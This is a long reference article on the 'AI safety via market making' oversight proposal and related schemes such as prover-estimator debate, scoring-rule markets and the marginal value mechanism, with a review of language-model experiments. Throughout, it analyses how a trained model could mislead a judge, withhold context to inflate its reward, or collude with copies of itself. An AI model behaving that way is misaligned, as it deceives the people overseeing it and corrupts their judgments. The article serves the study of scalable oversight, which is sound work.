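These results are lower bounds. Each shows that a scheme can handle at least the problems in a class, and a better proof could raise the bound, as happened with amplification within the month. The table therefore doesn't show that market making is stronger than debate, and nobody has even proved that PSPACE is larger than P. Hubinger tried but failed to extend his proof to debate, because the judge can only assess debates of polynomial length, but that doesn't rule out another proof.

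The results also apply only to models that have reached the lowest possible loss. One commenter argued that such models can't be built, because no practical machine can solve problems beyond P. Safety arguments about optimal models would then be of little use for judging real ones. Hubinger agreed that the arguments don't necessarily carry over. He thought researchers therefore also need guarantees for models that fall short of the optimum, but he didn't count this against the schemes.

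Shah thought the complexity analysis made sense only as an analogy. He said he could solve small cases of some problems outside P (assuming, as most researchers do, that P and NP differ), but could not multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, whereas people have limited time and memory. He still considered the analysis worthwhile, and compared it to a proof that a reinforcement learning algorithm works under ideal conditions. He would have more faith in an algorithm with such a proof, even if the conditions never held exactly.

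He also found the new proofs less convincing than the original one for debate. The debate proof relies on two opponents narrowing down their disagreement, which is close to how people hope debate will work on real questions. The proofs for market making and amplification have the judge simulate a computer step by step, which nobody expects to happen.

The amount of human judgment available is another limit. In the EXP proof, the answer to a single question can depend on about 10³⁰ intermediate answers. People could judge only a tiny fraction of these, so the predictor would have to generalise correctly to the rest. A later commenter similarly doubted that R was the right class for market making, because the analysis ignores practical limits on human data, but had no alternative formal model.

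### Prover-estimator debate

Like market making, the more recent prover-estimator debate has one model that assigns probabilities to claims and another that tries to exploit its mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed it to address a weakness that Barnes described in 2020 (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). In an ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent cannot find the mistake, even when both sides know there is one.

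Their example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but to win they have to say which one, and that would mean finding a factor.

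The new protocol gives the two models different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into smaller claims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims. These imply a new probability for the original question.
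4. If the prover correctly called the direction of the change, it earns an amount proportional to the size of the change. If it called the wrong direction, it loses that amount. The estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.8, but the probabilities it later gives the claim's parts imply 0.5. A prover that had said 0.8 was too high would earn 0.3 on average, before adjusting for the greater weight given to later rounds.

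The estimator no longer needs to find the factor. If one of the ten ranges contains the factor and neither model knows which, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. A prover that picks a range at random and calls the estimate too low gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it gains nothing on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two limits on the prover's reward. Let d be the depth to which the prover breaks down the question, and let ρ measure how sensitive a claim is to small errors in its parts. If the prover can answer all the smaller claims correctly and the argument is no more sensitive than ρ allows, then against any estimator:

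honest prover's average reward ≥ 1 / ρ^(d + 1)

Against any prover, there is an estimator that achieves:

prover's average reward ≤ (share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d + 1) + η

Here η is a small error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. A prover that gives the right answer only 60% of the time can therefore earn little more than 60% of what an honest prover is guaranteed. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each round has only a few smaller claims. Part of that computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in a round, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

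Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined this sensitivity. The current version, from July 2026, defines ρ so that if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. For example, if two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4, because many studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed.

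The protocol works poorly on Shah's list of numbers. A total is right only if both subtotals are right, which gives a ρ of 2, and the guaranteed reward halves at every level. The reward is 1/16 for eight numbers and about one two-millionth for a million, so training would have very little signal to learn from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove exact mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and use the protocol only for claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

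### How close is the likeness?

The estimator resembles the predictor and the prover resembles the adversary, although the paper's references do not include Hubinger's post. The new protocol is in one respect even closer to a market than market making is, because the prover must commit to a direction before the probability moves. If the prover labels 0.8 too high and the probability falls to 0.5, its reward is 0.3, just as a trader would make 30 cents by selling a share at 80 cents and buying it back at 50. The adversary in market making gets the same 0.3 without committing to a direction.

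This matters when the change is unpredictable. If the next probability is equally likely to be 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower, the adversary earns 0.1 either way, while the prover earns nothing on average. But adding the same rule to market making would not solve Shah's coin problem, because the adversary knows which coin it will reveal and could predict the direction correctly every time.

The estimator gives the probability that a claim is true, whereas the predictor in market making only forecasts what the judge will believe. The human checks the estimator's probability only through one small claim at the end, so a judge who is easily misled on large questions but reliable on small ones would do less damage in the estimator's protocol, as long as the large question breaks down into small ones.

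Market making and prover-estimator debate also differ in which model they keep. Market making keeps the predictor, which assigns the probabilities. The theorems for prover-estimator debate are about getting correct answers from the prover, and the estimator's job is to keep the prover honest. The prover must also plan across rounds to choose which claim to examine next, so the protocol lacks the per-step myopia that Hubinger considers an advantage of market making.

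The factoring example reveals a weakness in Hubinger's citations that the newer protocol avoids. His judge accepts the predictor's most likely answer to each sub-question. If the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of ten ranges, the most likely answer for every range is that it contains no factor. An adversary could quote all ten answers and conclude that the number is prime, even though the predictor gave each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Quoting the probabilities would help, but the judge would also need to know how the answers depend on each other. Ten independent claims with a 90% chance each would all be true about 35% of the time, but these ten can't all be true, because one of the ranges must contain the factor. In the newer protocol, the estimator has to state a joint distribution over all the claims in a round, which includes how they depend on each other.

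## Should arguments be paid for moving beliefs or for improving decisions?

In *AI safety via market making*, the adversary earns the same reward whether it moves the forecast towards the judge's final answer or away from it. In the contract example, it earned 0.3 for a step in the wrong direction. Hubinger relies on later arguments to correct such steps. Other schemes reward a contribution only if it turns out to have helped.

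### Paying for movement towards the outcome

The market scoring rule is the best known of these. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) presents it as a remedy for markets with too few traders. If only one person knows something about an event, and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will bet against that person, so an ordinary market won't reveal what that person knows. Under the scoring rule, an automated market maker accepts every bet and pays each trader the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one it replaced. In the logarithmic version, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so traders gain if they raised that probability and lose if they lowered it.

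Suppose two traders moved the price the same way the adversary's arguments moved the forecast, and a court later ruled on the contract.

| Trade | Court allows subletting | Court forbids it | Hubinger's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.3 | −0.69 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.15 | −0.29 | 0.7 |

The total payout depends only on the first and last prices, so moving the price back and forth earns nothing extra. This also means that if the price starts at 0.5, the market's sponsor can lose at most 0.69 nats, however many people trade.

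Hanson's traders state probabilities, whereas Hubinger's adversary supplies arguments. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) describes a mechanism for people who have information but don't want to work out what it implies. They report what they know, and the mechanism calculates how much each report improved the forecast. If everyone is truthful, it pays the same amounts as a market scoring rule in which each trader moves the price once.

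Both schemes need someone to check the outcome, which is rarely possible for the questions that market making is meant to answer.

### Using the last report as the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score forecasts against the last forecast in the market instead of the actual outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. Once it closes, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns the amount by which their forecast improved on the previous one.

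If the judge's answer of 0.7 is the standard in the contract example, this rule would give the adversary −0.317 nats for the clause on page 310 and 0.339 nats for the amendment, so the adversary would no longer gain from the misleading step.

Forecasters might try to mislead whoever reports last, since their payment depends on that person's forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is still an equilibrium if enough forecasters report in between and each has separate evidence about the same hidden fact. The last forecaster then knows too much for any one person to sway. Those who report too near the end for this protection to work receive the flat fee.

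Their proof does not apply to market making, where every argument comes from the same adversary. Arguments from one model are not independent observations, and the judge may know little beyond what the model has written. If the model misleads the judge throughout, scoring its arguments against the judge's final answer will reward it for doing so.

### What a change of belief is worth

A large change of belief can be useless to someone who has to act on it. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a person who will choose one action if the probability of an event is above 0.5 and another if it is below. News that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 changes what they do, and is worth 0.4 in this example. News that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, because they would have chosen the same action anyway. Hubinger's distance reward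 would be almost the same for both, at 0.41 and 0.39.

Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in at least one decision problem. They prove that no metric is valid, so the absolute distance in Hubinger's yes-or-no version is not valid. The squared distance is valid, and so is the KL divergence that he uses for open questions. The KL divergence is the value of news to someone whose forecasts earn a logarithmic score.

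They also show that, in the settings they study, the valid measures are exactly the payments that never give an informant a reason to delay. In the earlier example with 25 documents, an adversary paid by distance gained a lot by showing them one at a time. If it were paid the squared distance instead, each step of 0.1 would earn 0.01, for an average total of 0.25. Showing all the documents at once would earn 0.5², which is also 0.25.

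A valid measure therefore addresses Christiano's worry about evidence in small pieces, at least on average. But it values each piece of news by what the person believes right after hearing it, and that belief may be mistaken.

### Why context goes unsaid

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate the problem with an abstract example, which the following story makes concrete. A judge puts the chance that a company will go bankrupt at 0.1. A model could tell the judge that the company's auditor has resigned, which alone would raise the estimate to 0.4. It could also tell the judge that the auditor resigned from all its clients because the auditor was closing down. A judge who knew both facts would put the chance at 0.2.

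If the model is rewarded as soon as the judge has read its message, it earns more by leaving out the second fact. The paper shows this with the logarithms of the ratios 0.4/0.1 and 0.2/0.1, which are the gains if the bankruptcy happens. The table below instead averages the gains over both outcomes, weighted by the judge's belief when the model is rewarded. These averages are this reference's own calculations, and they rank the messages in the same order as the paper does.

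| Message | Judge's belief | Distance moved | Paid at once (nats) | Paid at the end (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resignation | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| The context, sent second | 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Both facts in one message | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The resignation alone earns 0.311 nats immediately, while both facts together earn 0.044. The KL reward is the same as the "paid at once" column, so it has this flaw even though it is a valid measure. Across all cases in which the auditor has resigned, the facts earn an average of 0.355 nats whether they are sent separately or together. But the model can choose based on the case it is in, sending the facts separately when the context weakens its claim and together when the context strengthens it.

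A careful judge could detect this. With the paper's figures, learning that the auditor was not closing down would raise the estimate to 0.5, and a message with both facts would then earn 0.511 nats. The model would therefore always mention good context, and a judge who understood its incentives would take silence as a sign of bad context. This inference requires the judge to know what kind of context might exist and that the model has it, which they often won't on a question far beyond their expertise.

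Under Hubinger's distance reward, the adversary would also begin with the resignation alone, which earns 0.3. But if there were a next round, it would earn another 0.2 by adding the context, and the judge would then learn both facts.

### Paying at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose what they call the marginal value mechanism. It works as follows:

1. The judge has a decision to make and notes which option they would choose with no help.
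2. A copy of the model sends a message, and the judge notes which option they would choose now.
3. More copies do the same, one after another, until a copy expects to do no better than stay silent.
4. With every message in view, the judge estimates how good each of the noted options was.
5. Each copy earns the estimated value of the option chosen after its message, minus the value of the option chosen before it, minus the cost of the message.

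When the judge is deciding what probability to report and its payoff is a logarithmic score, this gives the last column of the table. A copy that mentions only the resignation loses 0.047 nats once another copy has added the context. A copy that mentions both facts earns 0.044 nats, so the first copy should now mention both.

The paper presents the mechanism as a generalisation of market making to tasks beyond yes-or-no forecasts. The mechanism covers any choice whose results the judge can value, such as which treatment to fund. But it doesn't reduce to Hubinger's scheme when the task is a yes-or-no forecast, because the payments differ, as the table shows. It also has no predictor, so developers would keep the model that writes the messages, and the judge has to state a choice after each message instead of once at the end. Developers could train a predictor to stand in for the judge at the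 intermediate steps, but its mistakes would then affect the rewards.

One benefit of basing rewards on the judge's own choices is that an adversary always gets zero for staying silent. It would therefore have no reason to randomly withhold a counterargument, which could increase its reward under Hubinger's rule.

The judge also has to remember all of the messages until it makes the decision. In a related example from the paper, someone buying information can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. One message says that legumes are toxic, another says that rice is unhealthy, and a third explains that boiling legumes removes the toxins. If the buyer uses the third message only to decide which of the others to buy, and then forgets it, they will eat rice even though boiled legumes would be better.

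### Copies that cooperate

The payments add up to the judge's final estimate of the total improvement, minus the cost of the messages. This is not a zero-sum game, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that a fixed number of copies might collude to maximize the total. In the bankruptcy example, the copies would share 0.311 nats if they stopped after the resignation, but 0.044 if one of them added the context. The two researchers hope to prevent collusion by always allowing another copy to join, since the newcomer could earn 0.092 nats by breaking the agreement.

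That works only if the newcomer tries to maximize its own reward rather than the total. The copies are all the same model, and if developers trained it on the sum of the rewards, it would learn to withhold the context. They would have to train each copy only on the reward for its own message, much as Hubinger requires for his adversary. But here that reward depends on what other copies say later, so each copy has to predict their messages even if it isn't trying to increase their rewards. An inspector who wants a model that never thinks beyond its current output would find this one harder to approve.

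### The equilibrium theorem

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state a theorem about how this game ends if everyone plays perfectly. They use the idea of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each copy makes its best choice given how the later copies would respond, whatever has already happened. According to the theorem:

- The first message is "inextensible", which roughly means that nobody can profitably add to it.
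- Every later copy stays silent.
- Among all inextensible messages, the first copy sends the one that looks most valuable to the judge immediately after reading it.

The exact definition allows for attacks that can be answered. A new message extends the earlier ones if the judge, having just read it, thinks it improved the decision by at least its cost. A first message is inextensible if every extension of it has a further extension that makes the exchange inextensible again. The chain must end at a point where no extension exists.

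As written, the chain never stops, because the definition requires only that an extension have a value of at least zero. An empty message changes nothing and incurs no penalty, so its value is zero and it extends every message. No message is therefore inextensible, and the theorem's first claim cannot be true. Requiring a value above zero would fix this.

The proof has another gap. It argues that the first message must be inextensible because otherwise the second copy "would have a profitable deviation". But an equilibrium can include the second copy speaking on its turn, so this is not a contradiction. Such an equilibrium is ruled out because the first copy would earn more by making both points itself. In the bankruptcy example, adding the context to its own message raises the first copy's payment from −0.047 to 0.044. The increase, 0.092 when calculated from the unrounded payments, is exactly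 what the second copy would have earned.

The same step is needed to show that an answered attack loses money. A profitable third message might support the second one instead of refuting it, and the second copy would then still profit. But in that case the second copy could have combined the two messages into one that nobody could profitably answer, so the first message would not have been inextensible.

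With the stricter definition and this extra step, the theorem appears to hold. The paper's assumptions allow the step, because every copy has the same information and the penalty for a combined message is the sum of the separate penalties. The step would fail if developers limited the length of messages to save the judge's time. If each message had room for only one of the two facts about the auditor, a copy that started with the resignation would lose 0.047 nats once the closure followed, and one that started with the closure would lose 0.019 once the resignation followed. The first copy would therefore do best to stay silent. Every other copy would face the same choice, so the judge's belief would stay at 0.1 instead of reaching 0.2.

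Hubinger's distance reward would elicit both facts here, because it rewards mentioning the resignation whether or not that misleads anyone. Rewarding usefulness discourages misleading claims, but it can also discourage giving the first half of a true explanation.

The theorem also assumes that the judge updates beliefs perfectly and shares the model's starting assumptions. More information improves such a judge's decisions on average. A real judge may become more wrong with each message, and the mechanism would then reward the messages that misled the judge. If an argument persuades the judge to ignore everything that comes later, the judge will still think at the end that the argument was very helpful.

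### True claims that cost too much to defend

Even a perfect judge may never receive the best message. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with an example that has two options and three pieces of information. In a concrete version, a city must decide whether to close a bridge. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The city initially thinks the bridge should stay open, but someone with all the information would close it.

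The first piece of information is a photograph of a crack, which would persuade the city to close the bridge. The second is a report that the crack is only in the paint, which would persuade it to reopen the bridge. The third is a load test that shows that the report is wrong. The photograph and the report cost almost nothing, but the load test costs 100.

If one copy sends the photograph, another can earn about 1 by sending the report. Nobody will then pay for the load test, which would cost 100 and earn only 1. The judge ends up believing that the bridge should stay open, so the copy that sent the photograph loses about 1 and would have done better to say nothing. The bridge therefore stays open, even though the photograph alone would have led to the right decision at almost no cost.

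The authors accept that their mechanism falls short of the ideal, in which the model would always send whatever is best in light of everything it knows. They hope instead for a limit on how much worse the result can be:

value of the message sent ≥ value of the best message − cost of defending the best message

Both values are the ones a judge with all the model's information would assign. The paper does not prove this or say exactly how to measure the cost of defence, but it suggests that such a limit could also help compare oversight methods.

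The bridge example fits the proposed limit, since the city loses 1 and the defence costs 100. If the right decision were worth 200, a copy could earn 100 by supplying the load test. Anyone who sent the misleading report would then expect to lose 200, so nobody would send it. The threat of the test would protect the photograph without anyone having to pay for the test.

That protection weakens if an opponent can raise several objections at once. Suppose a single cheap message gives three separate reasons to dismiss the crack. Each would be enough to keep the bridge open, and refuting each requires a separate test that costs 100. A full defence now costs 300, more than the 200 at stake. Refuting only one objection would not change the decision, so it would earn nothing and still cost 100. The photograph would again go unsent, at a loss of 200. Any useful limit would have to count the cost of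 answering everything an opponent could fit into one message, and a language model needs very little compute to write another plausible objection.

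## What happened when it was tried with language models?

No published experiment appears to have trained a predictor and an adversary as Hubinger proposed. Two projects prompted existing language models to play these roles, and a third had language models trade in a more ordinary prediction market. The projects give some evidence about how models respond to each other's arguments, but none about whether training would lead to a stable answer.

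### A course project

Cameron Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) is a programming notebook that won the scalable oversight prize in an AI alignment course. It used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as the agents in Hubinger's procedure. The notebook did not yet include reinforcement learning or the step that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, so neither model learned from the runs.

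The project showed only that existing models could follow instructions for the roles. Holmes wrote that the project "falls short of evaluating the effectiveness of the proposal" and listed a lot of future work.

### One model as both market maker and trader

Gho and colleagues published a much larger test in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. (They cite Hubinger's 2020 post under Holmes's name.) They used the same model in both roles. As the market maker, it answered a yes-or-no question with a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. As the trader, it read this judgment and wrote a one-sentence argument to move the number as far as possible. The market maker then read the trader's arguments and judged the question again. A run ended after ten judgments, or earlier if it passed the convergence test described above, which needs at least three judgments.

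One of the paper's sample prompts is about whether it was morally wrong for someone to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. The market maker's answer is 0.0, which means complete certainty that this was acceptable. Since the number can't go lower, the trader can move it only by arguing that the person did something wrong.

The researchers tested 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, and Scruples contains moral dilemmas from online advice forums. The other two are the justice and commonsense parts of the ETHICS benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points the market maker's accuracy changed from its first judgment to its last, averaged over each family of models.

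| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS Commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS Justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The Qwen models account for most of the improvement. They became more accurate in 33 of their 35 results, while the GPT and Llama models did in only 25 of 45. The largest gain was 20.1 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on ETHICS Justice. The largest loss was 3.5 points, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ETHICS Commonsense. The Llama family's average on TruthfulQA depends heavily on its largest model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained an average of 1.0.

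On ETHICS Justice, four of the five GPT models and three of the four Llama models became less accurate. The paper reports the GPT average as −1.00, but its five individual results average −0.31. The reported figure is the average without GPT-4.1 nano, the only GPT model that improved.

Gho and colleagues report no error bars, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller changes are real. The TruthfulQA figures are consistent with a set of 790 questions. If that is the size of the set, the 0.51-point gain for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b amounts to four more correct answers. If 50 answers had switched between right and wrong at random, the net change would typically be about seven answers, or 0.9 points.

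The paper also reports that medium-sized models gained the most. It attributes this to small models reasoning too poorly to use the arguments, and to large models already being accurate and having little room to improve. The Qwen results on ETHICS Justice fit this pattern. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters each gained 18 to 20 points, while the largest gained 0.4. But on Scruples the largest Qwen model gained more than the smaller Qwen models, and on TruthfulQA the largest Llama model gained more than the smaller Llama models.

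### The claimed advantage over debate

Gho and colleagues also claim that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. The revised paper gives no accuracy figures for debate and does not describe how they ran the debates or which models they used for them. They add in the conclusion that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations, again without figures. The 8% claim may rest on real experiments, but readers cannot check it.

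### What the gains measure

In Hubinger's scheme, the market maker predicts what a separate judge will believe. Here the market maker answers the question itself, so it is also the judge. It first answers without seeing any arguments, and it gives its final answer after reading them.

If training had succeeded, the gains in the table would be zero, because the first forecast would already match the final answer. The gains are better understood as measuring how much more accurate the training target would be than the model's unaided answer. A predictor trained to forecast the final judgment would have a much better target for the Qwen model that gained 20 points on ETHICS Justice. For the Llama model that lost 3.5 points on ETHICS Commonsense, the same training would make the first answer worse.

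Using one model for both roles also removed the problem that market making is meant to solve, because the trader had no information that the market maker lacked.

The trader was also told not to make up information, an instruction that a trained adversary would have reason to ignore. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and have not explored how well the method would work against deception.

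### Would a second attempt have done as well?

The market maker answered each question at least three times, unless the run ended early, and wrote out its reasoning each time. Some of the gain could come from this extra reasoning rather than from the trader's arguments. The paper does not include the simple control of asking the market maker the same question the same number of times without a trader.

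The nearest evidence comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by seven of the same eight authors and two others. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revised its own answers over three rounds. Its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2% on TruthfulQA, and by 12.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

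This counts against the idea that any second attempt helps. But the test involved only one Llama model, and most of the gains in the earlier paper came from Qwen models, which may make better use of extra reasoning. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because in the same paper's main experiment the model's accuracy without any revision was 70.2%, only 3 points above that of the revised answers.

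Another possibility is that the market maker sometimes reversed its answer in response to the trader, whether or not the trader was right. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer makes it right. A model that starts with 40% of its answers right and reverses half of all its answers at random will end up with 50% right, a gain of 10 points. A model that starts at 80% and randomly reverses a tenth of its answers will fall to 74%. The published table gives only the gains, not the starting accuracies, so this explanation remains possible for models that began below 50%. A start below 50% is most plausible on TruthfulQA, whose questions were designed to draw out false beliefs.

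### A market with adversarial traders

Begin and colleagues mainly studied a different mechanism, in which ten copies of a model traded in a market that used Hanson's scoring rule. The traders saw the question and the current prices, but they did not exchange arguments and had no judge to persuade. Each trader started with $100 and could bet in three rounds on each question. It bought shares in its chosen answer if its stated confidence was higher than the price, and it spent a larger fraction of its money when the difference was larger. Traders carried their winnings and losses over to the next question.

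Suppose each answer costs 50 cents and the first trader is 95% confident in the right one. It spends $45, which raises the price of the right answer to 68 cents. An adversary that claims to be 95% confident in the wrong answer can now buy it for 32 cents. Because the gap between its claimed confidence and the price is larger than the first trader's was, the adversary spends $63 and pushes the price of the right answer down to 36 cents.

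The researchers told the adversaries to work out the true answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a form of debate in which the copies answer separately, read each other's answers and then answer again. Unlike the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, this form has no judge who decides between two opponents.

| Honest copies | Adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
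|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

One copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time, more often than the market in every row. Debate did better than the market when at least half of the copies were honest, and worse when most were adversaries. The 95% confidence intervals for the market and debate overlap in every row except the last. These results don't test the earlier claim about debate, because the market works differently. But the earlier experiments assumed honest participants, and with nine honest copies out of ten, debate was 6.4 points ahead of the market.

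Begin and colleagues also report that adversaries can deter themselves. When each adversary skipped its bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 65 cents, the accuracy of a market with eight adversaries rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. However, the experimenters' software used the correct answer to decide when adversaries would skip their bets. It removed hostile bets only when the market was right, so the improvement doesn't show that a trained adversary would choose to hold back. Begin and colleagues also call the improvement an upper bound, because their traders were overconfident and bet heavily.

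The finding most relevant to market making is about shared mistakes. Copies of the same model tended to be wrong on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.70 between their errors. The paper uses a standard formula to convert this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters, where N is the number of copies and ρ the correlation:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, since the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the researchers increased the number of traders from 5 to 40.

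Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimisation, a training stage that makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers raters preferred. In one pair of 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.56 before this stage and 0.80 after. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40.

Market making relies on a single adversary to find mistakes that the predictor and judge have missed, rather than on averaging many independent opinions. If all three come from the same model, they probably share many misconceptions, and the forecast may stop moving because none of them can produce the missing argument. Using different model families would be an easy way to reduce this problem, although Begin and colleagues measured the models' answers, not the arguments they would make.

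### Software that comes close

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server on which people or language models can buy and sell information. A buyer posts a question, sellers offer answers at a price, and a language model inspects the answers before deciding which to buy. It can also buy more information to help it decide. The server does not implement their proposed rule for rewarding a model's messages, and they report no experiment on that rule.

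*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) lists market making among existing proposals but does not test it. The paper's software lets researchers add a new method by writing its rules as a short program, so a version of market making with untrained models would need little new code.

One paper tested debate and several simpler methods on 100 school mathematics problems. Stronger models had to argue for both right and wrong answers, and some of them had a calculator. The judge was a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, with no calculator. The paper is useful for designing a test of market making because it argues that most earlier experiments measured the wrong thing.

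### Why accuracy is not enough

Those experiments, like the one by Gho and colleagues, measured how often the judge or model ended up with the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that a judge who believes whatever the stronger model says can be accurate without providing any oversight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models they tested, chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be very accurate. Market making with an honest trader could have the same problem. The arguments might help because the model usually tells the truth, even if the reward would encourage a trained adversary to lie.

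They propose measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth. The researchers have it argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, and record the probability that the judge gives to the answer it argued for. The measure, which they call the agent score difference, is:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the model argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the model argues for that, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is 0.29. A negative difference would mean that the model did better by arguing for the false answer.

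For their main results, the researchers used squared errors instead of logarithms, which makes the measure twice the gap between the two probabilities. The gap was about 0.7 for debate and about 0.6 whether the judge heard one argument or none. It was less than 0.2 for consultancy, in which the judge could question a single model arguing for one side. The researchers suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. A market-making judge only reads a transcript, so it may avoid that weakness.

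This measure needs adjustment for market making because the adversary does not have to defend a fixed answer. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and the forecast is 0.6. If the best honest argument moves the forecast to 0.8 and the best misleading one moves it to 0.3, the adversary gets a reward of 0.2 for the honest argument and 0.3 for the misleading one. Once the predictor has learned to account for a likely rebuttal, the misleading argument might move the forecast only to 0.5, for a reward of 0.1. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison throughout training to see whether honest arguments come to earn the higher reward, as Hubinger hopes.

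### What a faithful test would include

The test would have to train both the predictor and the adversary. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training on the weak judge's signal. They used untrained debaters as a proxy for trained ones. That is harder to justify for market making, because users get the predictor's first forecast as their answer, and an untrained predictor hasn't learned what the judge will believe. The adversary would also have to learn from a separate reward for each argument and be allowed to lie.

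The judge should be separate from both models and know less than the adversary. Researchers could create this gap by giving only the adversary a long document or a calculator, or by using a weaker model as the judge. A model judge would make thousands of judgments affordable, but some runs would need human judges to show whether people respond to the arguments as the model does.

The experiments so far can't distinguish failed training from successful training on an unreliable judge. To do that, researchers would need questions with known answers, and they should keep those answers out of training. After training, they would give the predictor new questions without any arguments and compare its first forecast with both the judge's answer after a full run and the truth. If the predictor matched the judge 95% of the time but the judge was right only 60% of the time, training would have worked,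 but on a poor target. If instead the judge were right 90% of the time and the predictor matched the judge only 60% of the time, training would have failed despite a good target.

To find out what the adversary contributes, researchers would also need several comparisons that use the same judge and questions:

- A predictor trained on the judge's answers without any arguments.
- A judge who answers repeatedly, with as much computation as a market-making run but no adversary.
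- A judge who reads only the adversary's first argument.
- A debate of the same length between models with the same training budget.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* uses similar controls for debate, comparing full debates with direct answers, consultancy and debates that stop after the opening statements. It also notes that earlier results on debate were mixed, and were better when the debaters could bring up evidence that the judge lacked. A test of market making should therefore include some questions where the judge can see all the evidence and some where the judge can't.

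Finally, researchers would have to check whether training converges. Small artificial games would be a good place to start because their solutions are known. Before anyone pays for a large experiment with language models, two small networks could play Shah's game with a single coin, which would show whether the adversary learns to withhold evidence.

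## Why did so little work follow?

Hubinger published his proposal in mid-2020. Holmes built the first known demonstration with language models in 2024, and Gho and colleagues released their experiments in November 2025, more than five years after the proposal. No one, including Hubinger, appears to have explained publicly why the idea went undeveloped for so long. Any explanation therefore has to rest on remarks Hubinger made in other discussions, on what he and others worked on instead, and on whether the dates fit.

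### How often people mentioned it

The AI Alignment Forum's topic page for the method, *Market making (AI safety technique)*, is a stub with three posts: Hubinger's original, a 2022 overview of what interpretability research might contribute to alignment, and *Learning the smooth prior*, also from 2022.

By late August 2026, an online copy of *AI safety via market making* listed 32 posts and comments that link to it, counting cross-posted items once.

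| Year | Posts and comments linking to the proposal |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 5 |
| 2023 | 3 |
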